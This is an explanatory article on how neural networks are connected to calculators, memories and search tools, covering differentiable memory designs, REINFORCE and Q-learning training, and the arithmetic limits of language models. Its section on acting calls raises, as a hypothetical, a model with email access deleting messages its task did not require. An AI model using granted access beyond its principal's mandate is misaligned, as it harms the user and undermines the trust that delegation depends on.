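# Tool calling in neural networks: how a model is connected to outside computers and memory, when it should call them, and what can go wrong

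## What does it mean to connect a neural network to an outside device?

In tool calling, a neural network sends a request to an outside program or machine, such as a calculator, a search engine or another company's server, and receives the result as further input. By 2014 researchers had attached small networks to an external memory. Commercial chatbots now use the same basic scheme to search the web, run code and send email.

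### Nodes, weights and gradients

A neural network is a long arithmetic formula with adjustable numbers in it. People usually draw it as layers of nodes joined by lines, where each node holds one number. Software outside the network fills the input nodes, for instance with the brightness of every pixel in a photograph. Each later node multiplies the numbers that reach it by factors called weights, one for each line, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. The values of the output nodes, in the last layer, are the network's answer. In a network that sorts photographs, one output node might stand for "cat" and another for "dog", and the software picks the label whose node has the higher value.

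The weights come from training, which starts from arbitrary values and a supply of examples with known answers. For each example the training program computes a loss *L*, a single number that is large when the outputs are far from the right answer. For every weight *w* it then works out the derivative ∂L/∂w, which is the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose very slightly, and it moves the weight a small step the other way:

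w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

The constant η sets the size of the step. With η = 0.01 and a derivative of 0.5, the weight falls by 0.005. The gradient is the set of derivatives for all the weights. Backpropagation, the standard method for computing it, starts at the loss and works back through the operations that produced it, multiplying derivatives along the way. If an operation on a path has a derivative of zero, or no derivative, no training signal reaches earlier weights through that path. After training, the weights normally stay fixed.

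### Reserving nodes for a device

Connecting a neural network to an outside device means reserving some output nodes for operating the device and some input nodes for its reply. This is possible because the network's formula doesn't determine what its output numbers are used for. An engineer can attach an output node to the label "cat", to a steering motor or to the keys of a calculator. The network also has to run more than once, first to produce the request and again, after the device responds, with the response among its inputs.

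Zaremba and Sutskever (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, describe a general form of this arrangement. They call the network the controller, and it is the only part of the system that learns. It connects to each outside device through a separate interface, which has its own fixed set of inputs and outputs. Their examples of devices are a memory, a database, a search engine and software such as a theorem verifier, which checks whether a proof is valid. A search engine may well contain neural networks, but training the controller does not change them.

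The interfaces that Zaremba and Sutskever built were much simpler. One was a memory tape, a row of cells with a reading head over one of them. At each step the controller received the values stored near the head, then sent back a list of numbers to store and a move for the head (one cell left, one cell right, or stay). They point out that the designer of such a system can choose which tools the controller gets and shape them to suit it, whereas in most work on learning by trial and error the environment is given in advance.

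Suppose a network is connected to a calculator that multiplies a three-digit number by a two-digit one, and the network reads a word problem about 28 crates with 347 bolts in each. Fifty output nodes represent the two numbers, with ten nodes for each of the five digits, and one more output node means "send". On the first pass, the nodes for 3, 4, 7, 2 and 8 have the highest values in their groups, and the "send" node is above its threshold. The interface reads off 347 and 28, and the calculator computes 9,716. The interface then sets a bank of input nodes to represent 9,716, so on the second pass the network receives the product along with the original problem. The network only has to pick out the right numbers, send them and use the result. If it sent 374 instead of 347, the calculator would correctly multiply the wrong numbers and return 10,472.

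The same example shows the main obstacle to training. Suppose the network did send 374. Ideally, backpropagation would lead to small corrections in the nodes for the last two digits. But the interface takes only the highest node in each group, so raising the node for 7 slightly in the last group has no effect until it overtakes the node for 4, when the digit changes abruptly. The derivative is therefore zero almost everywhere. An interface that accepts only definite choices and passes back no gradient is called a discrete interface. Search engines have one too, since there is no query one percent of the way from "weather Oslo" to "weather Osaka". A differentiable interface responds smoothly to changes in the controller's output, so error gradients can pass back through it. Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, built a memory with a differentiable interface, and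 Zaremba and Sutskever worked on the discrete case.

### The same scheme in text

Most controllers in use today are language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or groups of digits from a fixed list. The network has an output node for every token on the list, and the node's value determines how likely that token is to come next. The software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Developers cut text in different ways, so the number 347 is one token for Meta's Llama 3 8B but three tokens, one for each digit, for the Qwen models (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026, *Close enough?*).

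A language model sends its request to the calculator as a run of tokens in an agreed format, not through dedicated nodes. Ordinary software around the model, known as the harness, detects the request, runs the calculator and adds "9,716" to the text, and the model continues from there. In this arrangement, the device is called a tool and the request is called a tool call. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's reference page for its flagship model, lists text as the model's only form of output. It also lists image generation, a code interpreter and computer control as supported tools, all of which the model uses by writing text.

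Zaremba and Sutskever's terms still fit. The language model is the controller, and the format and harness together are the interface. Their controller started with no information about its devices and had to discover by trial what each output did. But they allowed that a controller might start with such knowledge, and a language model does, because its training text contains many descriptions of calculators and search engines.

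### Reasons for attaching a device

Exact arithmetic is the clearest example. Bolton and colleagues gave five small open models 16,991 multiplications, ranging from one digit by one digit to three digits by four digits, with no tools and only enough room to write the answer. The best model got 60.8 percent right and the worst 25.0 percent. Wrong answers were often close to the correct ones. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, it was off by 1.1 percent on average. On 347 × 28, that would be an error of about 100, which is acceptable in a rough estimate but not in an invoice.

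Larger models do better, but they still made arithmetic errors in 2025. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested that year's leading models on addition, with 100 problems at every length from 1 to 100 digits and an instruction to write just the answer. Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all became less accurate as the numbers grew. Tokens seem to partly explain this, because GPT-5's software splits digits into groups of three, and GPT-5 was more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution stayed accurate, because it usually computed the sum with a short program. Bie and colleagues nonetheless doubt that fixing weaknesses one at a time will produce a reliable general system. That seems right, but it isn't a reason to deny a model a calculator. Neither paper tested the largest models of 2026, so these results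 don't show how much those models have improved at arithmetic without tools.

A second reason is that a model's training data doesn't cover recent events or private information. Anthropic's user tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* calls the facts held in a model's weights parametric memory, and describes them as a side effect of learning to predict text. OpenAI gives 30 April 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Fable 5. Such a model has no record of last week's election result unless someone puts it into the input or a search fetches it. The same is true of information that was never public, such as a customer's account balance.

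A language model is also limited by its context window, the maximum length of its input and output text. Apart from its weights, the text currently in that window is all the model has to go on. GPT-6 Astra's context window is 1,050,000 tokens. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the window to working memory and warns that accuracy and recall get worse as it fills, well before it is full. Tool replies take up part of the window because they come back as input.

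In *Beyond Accuracy*, Patil, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure working memory directly by asking seven models for long sums of one-digit products, like 6×7 + 5×3 + 8×4 + …. Every model scored 100 percent with up to 12 products, but accuracy collapsed somewhere between 20 and 30 for all of them, including two that differed about thirtyfold in size. Patil and colleagues conclude that the cause is architectural, because the networks have no registers for storing intermediate results. Seven models from 2024 and 2025 are limited evidence for such a broad conclusion. The models were also told to work step by step, which allows keeping a running total instead of holding twenty products at once, so the test may be measuring something besides storage. Whatever the cause, a five-line program can compute these sums.

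### Whether to call, and what to send

A connected network must decide whether to use the device and, if so, what to send. In the crate example, the "send" node makes the first decision and the fifty digit nodes make the second. A language model makes both decisions in the same stream of tokens. At some point it either starts writing a request or continues its answer, and if it starts a request, the tokens that follow determine the content.

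The model and the device can fail independently. Bie and colleagues examined the sums that Gemini 2.5 Pro still got wrong with code execution available, and found that the model had sometimes not used the tool and sometimes miscopied its answer. A more accurate tool would not have prevented either error. A failure to call the tool is harder to notice than a wrong query, because the query leaves a record that someone can inspect, whereas an answer written from memory looks much like any other answer.

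Anthropic describes Claude as choosing on every turn between answering directly and getting more information first. It says that raising a user setting called effort makes the model more likely to search, read and check before it answers.

### Calls that act, and for whom

Unlike a calculator, many tools change something outside the model. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, collected 177,436 publicly available tools for language models and sorted them by direct impact into perception tools, which read data; reasoning tools, which analyse it; and action tools, which change something outside the model, for example by editing a file or sending money. For most purposes two classes are enough. A reading call is a tool call meant only to fetch information, and an acting call is one meant to change something outside the model. The multiplication sent to the calculator is a reading call.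 We define the classes by what a call is meant to do because even a web search has some effect, since it at least gives the search company the query.

Stein estimates that action tools rose from 27 to 65 percent of total tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein measured use by downloads, which do not show whether any model called the tool, so the figure is better evidence of what developers equip models to do than of what the models do.

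Once a model can act through its calls, it matters on whose behalf it acts. A principal is a person or organisation for whom the model acts and whose instructions it should follow, such as the user or the company that deploys the model. Delegation is handing over a task together with the authority to carry it out, which is close to the definition in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026). *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) also includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability, and normally keeps the term for tasks above the level of a simple subroutine, so sending 347 × 28 to a calculator would hardly qualify. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) questions whether starting a machine is delegation at all, because the machine cannot refuse, and suggests calling it activation instead. That objection concerns who is responsible for the result and does not change what the machine can do once it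 is running with somebody's password.

A model's authority is whatever its credentials and permissions let its calls do, whether or not the principal wants it done. A model given full access to an email account to summarise the week's messages also has the authority to delete them. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, for the behaviour that the principal's mandate allows, so under that definition deleting the messages would be a violation of authority. In the broader sense, deleting them is within the model's authority, and the problem is that the principal granted more authority than the task needed.

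## How does a network learn to use a memory or calculator built to be differentiable?

Ordinary computer memory is read in discrete cells, so a program reads cell 12 or cell 13 and nothing in between. The differentiable memory in Graves and colleagues' Neural Turing Machine returns a blend of all its rows, in proportions that the controller sets. Earlier networks had also used separate memories. In 1992 Das, Giles and Sun attached an external stack, which gives access only to its top item, to a network that learned grammars with nested phrases. Graves and colleagues list that work among the precursors to theirs.

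### Reading and writing

The memory is a grid of numbers, with 128 rows of 20 numbers each in the 2014 experiments. At each time step, the controller receives the next piece of outside input and what it read from memory on the previous step. Some of its output nodes control one or more heads, the parts that read from the grid or write to it. Each head gives every row *i* an attention weight w(i) between 0 and 1, and these weights add up to 1, so a head can act on several rows at once. The attention weights change from step to step, unlike the network's trained weights.

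Reading returns a weighted sum of the rows:

r = Σᵢ w(i) · M(i)

Here M(i) is the list of numbers in row *i*. The interface multiplies each row by its attention weight and adds up the results. A head with all its attention on row 5 reads exactly row 5, and a head that splits its attention evenly between rows 5 and 6 reads their average.

To write, the controller sends an erase list *e*, with entries between 0 and 1, and an add list *a*. The interface then changes every row in two stages:

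M(i) ← M(i) · (1 − w(i) · e)

M(i) ← M(i) + w(i) · a

The first line shrinks the old contents and the second adds the new ones, both in proportion to the row's attention weight. Suppose a cell holds 2 and its new value should be 5. With an attention weight of 0.9 and an erase value of 1, erasing leaves 0.2, and adding 0.9 × 5 brings the cell to 4.7.

### Finding a row by its content

A head can look for a row that resembles something. The controller sends a key *k*, which is a list as long as a row, and a positive number β called the key strength. The interface compares the key with each row by cosine similarity:

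K(i) = k · M(i) / (|k| |M(i)|)

This multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds the products and divides by the lengths of both lists. The result is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A function called softmax then turns the similarities into attention weights:

c(i) = exp(β · K(i)) / Σⱼ exp(β · K(j))

The exponential makes every score positive and exaggerates the differences between them, more so when β is large. Dividing by the total makes the weights add up to 1.

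If a memory has the rows (2, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 6) and the key is (1, 0), the similarities are 1, 0 and 0. At key strength 1, the attention weights are about 0.576, 0.212 and 0.212, and the head reads (1.15, 2.12), which is a poor copy of the first row. At strength 5, the weights are about 0.987, 0.007 and 0.007, and the head reads (1.97, 0.07).

The blur lets gradients through. Suppose the right answer was in the second row, so the key was wrong. A hard lookup would still return the first row after any slight change in the key, so its derivative would be zero, as with the calculator's digits. In the soft lookup at strength 1, raising the second row's similarity from 0 to 0.1 raises its attention weight from 0.212 to 0.229, which changes the numbers the head reads. The derivative of a row's attention weight with respect to its own similarity is β · c(i) · (1 − c(i)), or 0.167 here. Backpropagation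 can multiply this derivative by the others in the chain and carry a correction back to the weights that produced the key.

Training also corrects what the controller writes to memory. The derivative of the reading with respect to a stored number is the attention weight on its row. So an error in what a head reads at step 40 can train the controller to write something better at step 12, even though nobody labelled that write as wrong.

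The signal gets weaker as the controller focuses more sharply. For the second row, the derivative is about 0.033 at strength 5 and about 0.00000004 at strength 20. A controller that focuses very sharply on the wrong row early in training therefore gets almost no signal to move its focus to another row.

### Moving by position

Some tasks call for the next row, whatever it contains. The Neural Turing Machine therefore passes the content weights through three more operations, each with settings from the controller. An interpolation gate *g*, between 0 and 1, mixes them with the head's attention weights from the previous step:

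b(i) = g · c(i) + (1 − g) · w_prev(i)

At g = 1 the head goes wherever the content lookup points, and at g = 0 it ignores the lookup and stays where it was. Then comes a shift:

d(i) = Σⱼ b(j) · s(i − j)

The list *s* says how much of the attention should move by each allowed distance, and the row after the last is the first. Zaremba and Sutskever's tape head moved left, moved right or stayed, whereas this one does some of each. If *s* is 0.1 for left, 0.8 for stay and 0.1 for right, a head that was entirely on one row ends up with 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 on three neighbouring rows. After many steps the focus would smear across the memory, so the last operation sharpens it:

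w(i) = d(i)^γ / Σⱼ d(j)^γ

Raising every weight to a power γ of at least 1 and then rescaling favours the largest weight. With γ = 3, the smeared weights become about 0.002, 0.996 and 0.002.

Graves and colleagues found that built-in shifts were essential for some kinds of generalisation, even though content lookup would be enough in principle if rows stored their own addresses among their contents.

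### Copying, recall and sorting

Graves and colleagues compared the Neural Turing Machine with a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a standard design of the time that keeps its memory in its own node values. In the copying task, the network received a sequence of random eight-bit lists and then had to reproduce it with no further input. Training sequences were 1 to 20 lists long. The Neural Turing Machine also copied sequences of 30 and 50 lists with very few mistakes. At 120 lists, it duplicated one, which pushed every later list back one place. The LSTM's copies deteriorated quickly beyond 20 lists.

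The attention weights show that the machine wrote each list to the next row, jumped back to the first, and read the rows in order, much as a programmer would write the procedure. Aleš (2016), in *Neural Turing Machines: Convergence of Copy Tasks*, later reported highly accurate copies at six times the training length. In a variant of the task, the machine had to repeat a sequence more times than in training. It kept copying but lost count, and after the eleventh repetition it produced the end marker every time.

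In associative recall, the network saw a list of items, then one of them again, and had to output the item that came after it in the list. Training lists had two to six items. The Neural Turing Machine's error fell close to zero within about 30,000 training examples, while the LSTM's was still higher after a million. The version with the simplest controller was nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, twice the longest length in training. In a test run with an LSTM controller, the machine stored a compressed code for each item, looked up the repeated item's code by content, and moved one row forward in memory to get the next item.

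For sorting, the network received 20 lists, each with a priority number, and had to return the 16 with the highest priority in order. It did far better than the LSTM, apparently by using the priority to decide where to write each list and then reading the rows in sequence. But the simplest controller needed eight heads working in parallel, and Graves and colleagues reported no test on longer inputs. The copying and recall results are therefore good evidence that the network learned a procedure that works on inputs longer than those it was trained on, while the sorting result is weaker evidence. These tests all used random bits, and the networks with the simplest controller had at most a few hundred thousand weights.

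### The Differentiable Neural Computer

The 2014 memory could not mark rows as free for reuse, its blocks of stored data could overlap, and after a jump the machine lost track of the order in which it had written things. *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory* (Graves, Wayne and colleagues, 2016) introduced a successor, the Differentiable Neural Computer, that fixed these faults. It keeps a usage number between 0 and 1 for every row. Writing to a row raises its number, the controller can lower the number after reading, and a write can go to the least used row. A second table has entries near 1 where one row was written straight after another, so a read head can move through the rows in the order they were written, or in reverse.

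Even this interface isn't perfectly smooth. Picking the least used row requires sorting the rows by usage, and the order changes in jumps. Graves and colleagues ignored these jumps when calculating the gradient because they didn't seem to matter for learning.

The differentiable neural computer was trained on random graphs, which are sets of points joined by labelled connections, and then tested on a map of central London's Underground without retraining. It first received the map as 84 connections in random order, each naming two stations and a line. *Differentiable neural computers* (Wayne and Graves, 2016) gives a typical question: starting at Bond Street, where do you end up after one stop on the Central line, four on the Circle line and two on the Jubilee line? The network answered 98.8 percent of such seven-step questions correctly. One read head followed the time links to fetch the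 instructions in order. Another sent a key containing a station and a line but no destination, and the memory returned the row that included the missing station.

It found the shortest route between stations four stops apart 55.3 percent of the time. On an invented family tree, it scored 81.8 percent on questions such as "Who is Freya's maternal great uncle?" The best LSTM tested never got past the first and easiest training stage of the journey task, where it averaged 37 percent.

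The machine is a poor route planner, since a textbook search program finds the shortest path on an 84-link map every time. The memory only stores the map, so the controller has to learn the search. The experiment does show that a network can learn from examples to store a map that was absent from its training and find routes through it. It doesn't show whether a network needs to learn the search at all, if a device could do that part.

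### A calculator with soft choices

*Neural Programmer* (Neelakantan, Le and Sutskever, 2015) gives a network nine built-in operations for answering questions about tables of numbers: sum, count, difference, greater than, less than, "and", "or", one that copies table entries into the answer, and a reset. The operations have no learned parameters. The controller runs for four steps, and at each step it assigns one set of probabilities to the operations and another to the table's columns.

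During training the interface runs every operation on every column and mixes the results by those probabilities. For a step that produces a number, the answer is:

answer = p(count) · count + p(difference) · difference + Σⱼ p(column j) · p(sum) · sum(j)

Suppose a question asks for the total of a column whose 10 rows add up to 120. The controller assigns that column a probability of 1, but gives "sum" a probability of 0.7 and "count" 0.3. The mixed answer is 0.7 × 120 + 0.3 × 10 = 87. This is wrong, but moving probability from "count" to "sum" brings the answer closer to 120, so gradient descent shifts the probabilities that way. After training, the interface runs only the most probable operation on the most probable column, which gives 120.

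Each row likewise has a probability of belonging to the selection. "Greater than" still makes a yes-or-no comparison for every entry, so no gradient passes through the comparison. The gradient instead reaches the controller through the controller's probability of picking that operation.

Neelakantan and colleagues trained the Neural Programmer on 50,000 questions with tables and answers, without ever showing it which operations to use. On one-column tables, it answered every test question correctly. On ten-column tables, it scored 99.13 percent, though more than a third of the question forms were new to it. When they varied the wording on five-column tables, accuracy fell to 88.99 percent. An LSTM reached about 80 percent on an easier version of the one-column task, but dropped to 30 percent when the test numbers ranged up to 50 instead of 10. The Neural Programmer avoids this drop because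 its addition is exact for numbers of any size. However, the questions all came from an artificial grammar, so the results are weak evidence of how well it would handle questions written by people.

These scores come from the hard version, so switching to it after training did little harm. This is probably because the controller was nearly certain of its choices by then. A controller that still put weights of 0.7 and 0.3 on two choices would have learned to rely on mixtures that the hard version never produces.

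### Cost and fragility

Soft reads and writes touch every row of the memory. Training adds to the burden because a simple implementation keeps a copy of the whole memory for each time step, so that backpropagation can work backwards through them. In *Scaling Memory-Augmented Neural Networks with Sparse Reads and Writes*, Rae, Hunt and colleagues (2016) found that a Neural Turing Machine run for 100 steps used about 30 megabytes with 64 rows and 29 gigabytes with 64,000. The Differentiable Neural Computer's table of links grows with the square of the number of rows, so a million rows would need a trillion entries, although its designers also tested an approximation that needs less memory.

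As a remedy, Rae and colleagues propose reading and writing only a few rows at a time, typically four or eight, and finding them with the kind of index that search software uses. With a million rows, one training pass took 7 milliseconds instead of 12 seconds. On simple tasks, the sparse version learned about as well as the full one, and sometimes better. However, it loses some of the smoothness, because gradients flow only through the rows that the index returns and not through the index itself.

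Training was also unstable. Zhang, Yu and Zhou (2015), in *Structured Memory for Neural Turing Machines*, found that with a large memory the machine had trouble converging, and its test error sometimes jumped. Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, looked at seven public versions and reported that in some the gradients became invalid numbers partway through training. They found that filling the memory with a tiny constant at the start worked best. With random starting values, which five of the seven versions used, the machine failed to learn the copying task in the time allowed. Collier and Beel's own version trained reliably on three tasks, so at least part of the instability came from details that the 2014 paper had not specified.

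The other systems also had to be trained carefully. In nearly all their experiments, Graves and colleagues found it essential to train the Differentiable Neural Computer on easy cases first. To train the Neural Programmer, Neelakantan and colleagues added random noise to the gradient and had to retune two settings for different random starting points. *Adding Gradient Noise Improves Learning for Very Deep Networks* (2015) reports that the noise helped the Neural Programmer in every case tried.

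### Devices that cannot be made smooth

Better engineering can reduce computation and fragility, but it can't give a real search engine a differentiable interface. The Neural Programmer could run all nine operations at every step because they take little computation and their results are numbers, which can be meaningfully averaged. A search engine would have to answer every possible query, and web pages can't be averaged into another web page. An outside company's server also doesn't return derivatives. When a call takes an action, such as sending an email, the model can't even try all the options, because it can't carry out each one fractionally.

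Designers can build a soft search over a collection they control, which is close to what Rae and colleagues did. For devices that belong to someone else, they usually train the network by trial and reward instead, or by having it imitate examples of good calls.

### Attention and newer memory modules

Soft reading later became central to language models, though it moved inside the network. Graves (2017) pointed out in *New Directions For Recurrent Neural Networks* that most networks with external memory, including those with a mechanism called attention, find things the same way, by comparing a key with what is stored. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, use attention throughout. For each new token, the network computes a query and compares it with a key stored for every earlier token. It then returns a softmax-weighted sum of the values stored with those keys.

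Attention in a transformer is the content lookup described above, with the text so far as the memory. The Neural Turing Machine is not clearly the ancestor of transformers, because attention for machine translation also dates from 2014 and Graves and colleagues cite it as an influence. Transformers add an entry for each token instead of erasing old ones, and the computation needed for a read still grows with the number of entries. When a transformer calls a calculator, it reads its own context through soft attention but sends the calculator a discrete request.

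Some researchers have gone back to separate trained memories, mainly to cope with very long texts. In the type that *TNT* (2025) describes, the memory is itself a small neural network with weights W. To store a value *v* under a key *k*, the software takes a training step while the main model is running:

W ← W − η · ∇L(f(W, k), v)

Here f(W, k) is the small network's output for the key, L measures how far that output is from *v*, and ∇L is the gradient with respect to W. The step moves the network's output for the key slightly closer to the value. To retrieve a value, the model runs the small network on a query. The memory stays the same size however much text goes through it, so it has to compress the text and can lose details.

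Titans, a 2024 design that *Decision Titan* (2026) summarises, adds a learned gate for forgetting and places such a module before attention, beside it or in its own layer. *Titan-Llama* (2026) adds modules of this kind to an existing model, Llama-3.2-1B. It restricts attention in the first four layers to blocks of text, trains only the added parts on sequences of up to 16,000 tokens, and reports better recall and reasoning over long texts. *TransMem* (2026) inserts a different trained module into the last four layers of Qwen3-4B and reports gains on three sets of long-context questions. *Mela* (Chen, 2026) combines a slowly changing memory for the gist with a faster one for detail, and reports better language modelling than ordinary transformers at every size tried.

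These are the developers' own results. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B are small models, with about one and four billion weights, so the gains may not carry over to the largest models, which already handle long texts much better and can also keep notes in files or searchable text.

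## How does a network learn to use a device that passes back no gradient?

A search engine passes back no gradient, but a training program can let the network try a query, score the outcome, and make the queries that scored well more likely. This is called reinforcement learning. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) described a family of such algorithms called REINFORCE, which Zaremba and Sutskever later used to train their controller.

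### Following the average reward

To use REINFORCE, the software turns the network's output values into probabilities and uses them to draw an action at random, whereas the calculator interface described earlier always took the node with the highest value. The result of any single try still changes in jumps, but the average reward over many tries changes smoothly as the probabilities change, so it has a gradient.

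If the network picks action *a* with probability p(a) and the action earns a reward R(a), the average reward is:

J = Σₐ p(a) · R(a)

Its derivative with respect to a weight *w* is:

∂J/∂w = Σₐ R(a) · ∂p(a)/∂w

Nobody has to differentiate the device, because the weights affect the reward only through the choice of action. The difficulty is that the sum covers every possible action, and there are far more possible queries than anyone could send. REINFORCE gets round this with a fact about logarithms. The derivative of log p is the derivative of p divided by p, so ∂p/∂w equals p · ∂log p/∂w, and the sum becomes:

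∂J/∂w = Σₐ p(a) · R(a) · ∂log p(a)/∂w

Every term now contains p(a), which makes the sum an average over actions drawn with the network's own probabilities. The program can therefore estimate it from a single try. It draws an action, observes the reward and changes each weight:

w ← w + η · R(a) · ∂log p(a)/∂w

The sign is a plus because training should raise the reward, rather than lower it like a loss. Backpropagation can compute the last factor because p(a) is an output of the network. Williams proved that, averaged over many tries, these changes follow the gradient of the average reward, though a single change can easily be in the wrong direction.

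### One decision about a calculator

Suppose a network's only decision is whether to call a calculator, and it gets 90 percent of its answers right when it calls and 60 percent when it doesn't. One output node holds a call score *s*, and the network calls with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), so at *s* = 0 it calls half the time. The reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The derivative of the log probability with respect to the call score is 1 − p after a call and −p after no call, so here it is 0.5 or −0.5. The expected gradient is:

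0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 × (−0.5) = 0.075

This is the same as p · (1 − p) · (0.9 − 0.6). With a step size of 1, an average update raises the call score to 0.075 and the probability of calling to about 0.519. The factor p · (1 − p) makes the expected gradient small when one option is rare. If the network called only 1 percent of the time, the expected gradient would be about 0.003, and 99 out of 100 tries would include no call.

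### Noise and baselines

Single estimates vary widely around the average of 0.075, with a standard deviation of about 0.43, nearly six times that average. In this example, a right answer raises the call score by 0.5 if the network called and lowers it by 0.5 if it didn't, and a wrong answer leaves it unchanged. So each time the network gets an answer right from memory, it becomes less likely to call, even though calling is the better policy.

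The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline *b* from the reward:

w ← w + η · (R(a) − b) · ∂log p(a)/∂w

The baseline leaves the average update unchanged as long as it does not depend on the action just drawn, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and the terms containing *b* cancel. With *b* = 0.75, the average reward in the example, a right answer moves the score 0.125 towards the action the network took, and a wrong answer moves it 0.375 away. The standard deviation of the update falls to about 0.20. Reducing the noise to a third of the signal takes about 290 tries without the baseline and 66 with it.

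A baseline can also change where training ends up. Williams considers a single choice between two options with fixed, positive rewards. Without a baseline, whatever the network tries becomes more likely, so an unlucky run can end with the network choosing the worse option. With any baseline between the two rewards, every update makes the better option more likely.

The expected reward isn't strictly the baseline with the least variance, as Williams had already noted, although *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) presents it that way. In the calculator example, the two are equal when the network calls half the time, but when it calls 90 percent of the time, the expected reward is 0.87 and the least-variance baseline is 0.63. Williams mentions simulations in which the least-variance baseline helped only slightly, so the expected reward is still a sensible default.

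### Tapes with movable heads

Zaremba and Sutskever gave their controller an input tape, an output tape and, for one task, a memory tape. They used REINFORCE to teach the controller where to move the heads and backpropagation to teach it what to write.

| Output of the controller | Possible values | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Move of the input head | left, stay, right | REINFORCE |
| Move of the memory head | left, stay, right | REINFORCE |
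| Move of the output head | stay, forward | REINFORCE |
| Contents of a memory cell | real numbers | backpropagation |
| Symbol on the output tape | a probability for each symbol | backpropagation |

Once the software has sampled the moves, everything else is ordinary arithmetic, so backpropagation works for the contents. Corrections can pass from a reading back to an earlier write, as in the Neural Turing Machine. A search engine doesn't allow this split because the text of a query is a series of discrete choices, so the network has to learn what to send by trial and reward as well.

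The controller received a direct training signal only when it moved the output head forward, because that was when the software compared its symbol with the correct one. In principle it could have put this off forever, so Zaremba and Sutskever capped the number of steps and forced a prediction once the number of steps left equaled the number of symbols left to write.

They set five tasks, with sequences drawn from 30 symbols:

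- Copy: write out the input.
- DuplicatedInput: the input contains every symbol three times, and the output should contain it once.
- Reverse: write the input backwards.
- RepeatCopy: write the input two or three times, depending on a number at the start.
- ForwardReverse: write the input backwards with an input head that can't move back.

Only the ForwardReverse task used the memory tape, so the other four tested how well the controller could move its heads over the input and output.

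With a plain LSTM as the controller, the system learned only two of the five tasks, Copy and DuplicatedInput. It learned all five with a "direct access" controller, which has built-in channels from the input to the memory and the output, and from the memory to the output. This controller only had to learn how far to open each channel. Much of the success therefore came from the built-in channels, and REINFORCE alone was not enough. Zaremba and Sutskever count the channels as a drawback, because they suit tasks that rearrange symbols and wouldn't help with many others.

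Training also needed a curriculum, a schedule that starts with easy cases and moves to harder ones. Without one, the system learned none of the tasks beyond sequences of about five symbols. The training program raised the length whenever the error rate fell below 20 percent, waited at least 100 updates between increases, and always mixed in some of the longest sequences. Starting with long sequences is hard because random moves rarely succeed on them. If only one series of moves works, a controller that picks among three moves at random finds it once in 59,049 tries when the series is ten moves long, and once in about 3.5 billion when it is twenty.

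Even with a curriculum, the system could not learn to add long numbers, or to do RepeatCopy with an input head that could only move forward. In a failed run of RepeatCopy, the memory head moved at random. The system sorted reasonably well, but with an ad hoc method that relied heavily on the controller's own node values. Zaremba and Sutskever conclude that patterns of memory access are difficult to learn with REINFORCE. Software errors added to the difficulty, because their early versions computed the gradient wrongly. They found the mistakes only after writing a checker that ran through every possible series of actions on a tiny problem and calculated the exact answer.

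### Arithmetic on a grid

Zaremba, Mikolov and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Simple Algorithms from Examples*, trained controllers on similar interfaces with Q-learning. In this method the network estimates, for each action *a* in a situation *x*, the total reward still to come, written Q(x, a). It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally a random one. After each action, the training program moves the estimate towards what happened:

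Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + α · [R + γ · max Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a)]

Here R is the reward just received, x′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the next actions a′. The constant α sets the step size, and γ, which is at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The controller received a reward of 1 for each correct symbol, and each attempt ended at the first mistake. As before, backpropagation trained the choice of symbol.

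The standard method often failed, so Zaremba and colleagues made three changes. They divided the estimates by the number of symbols left to write, used the actual rewards from several steps in a row, and added a penalty that lowered the estimates for wrong actions. The table shows the share of ten training runs that produced a controller that solved all 50 test problems.

| Task | Standard, length 100 | Improved, length 100 | Improved, length 1,000 |
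|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Walk (follow arrows on a grid) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Add two numbers | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| Add three numbers | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Multiply by one digit | 0% | 100% | 0% |

For reversing and walking, the improved method got these results only when the controller had no memory of earlier steps. Adding three numbers needed a special curriculum that began with sums that required no carrying.

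Zaremba and colleagues also trained controllers by showing them the correct moves, so the controllers did not have to search for good actions. The larger controllers still failed on long inputs. One LSTM, trained to reverse sequences of up to ten symbols, had learned to turn round after about ten steps instead of waiting for the end marker. Zaremba and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck was the controller rather than the search. That holds for the improved method, but standard Q-learning failed completely on three of the six tasks.

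The grid lined up the digits in columns and the head started on the last digit, which may have made addition easier. Zaremba and Sutskever had warned that the difficulty of addition depends on how the model receives the digits. The results therefore don't establish that Q-learning can add long numbers and REINFORCE can't.

Another experiment varied the number base. Training the controller to add two numbers took a median of 250 minutes in base 2, compared with 21 minutes in base 10. Binary digits are easy to get right by chance, so the controller often earned a reward after a wrong move.

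### Ten calls and one reward

Those lucky digits are a small example of the credit assignment problem, the difficulty of working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame for a result. Suppose a network makes ten tool calls and then answers correctly, but only one call fetched the crucial fact and the other nine were useless. REINFORCE, given only the final reward, makes all ten more likely.

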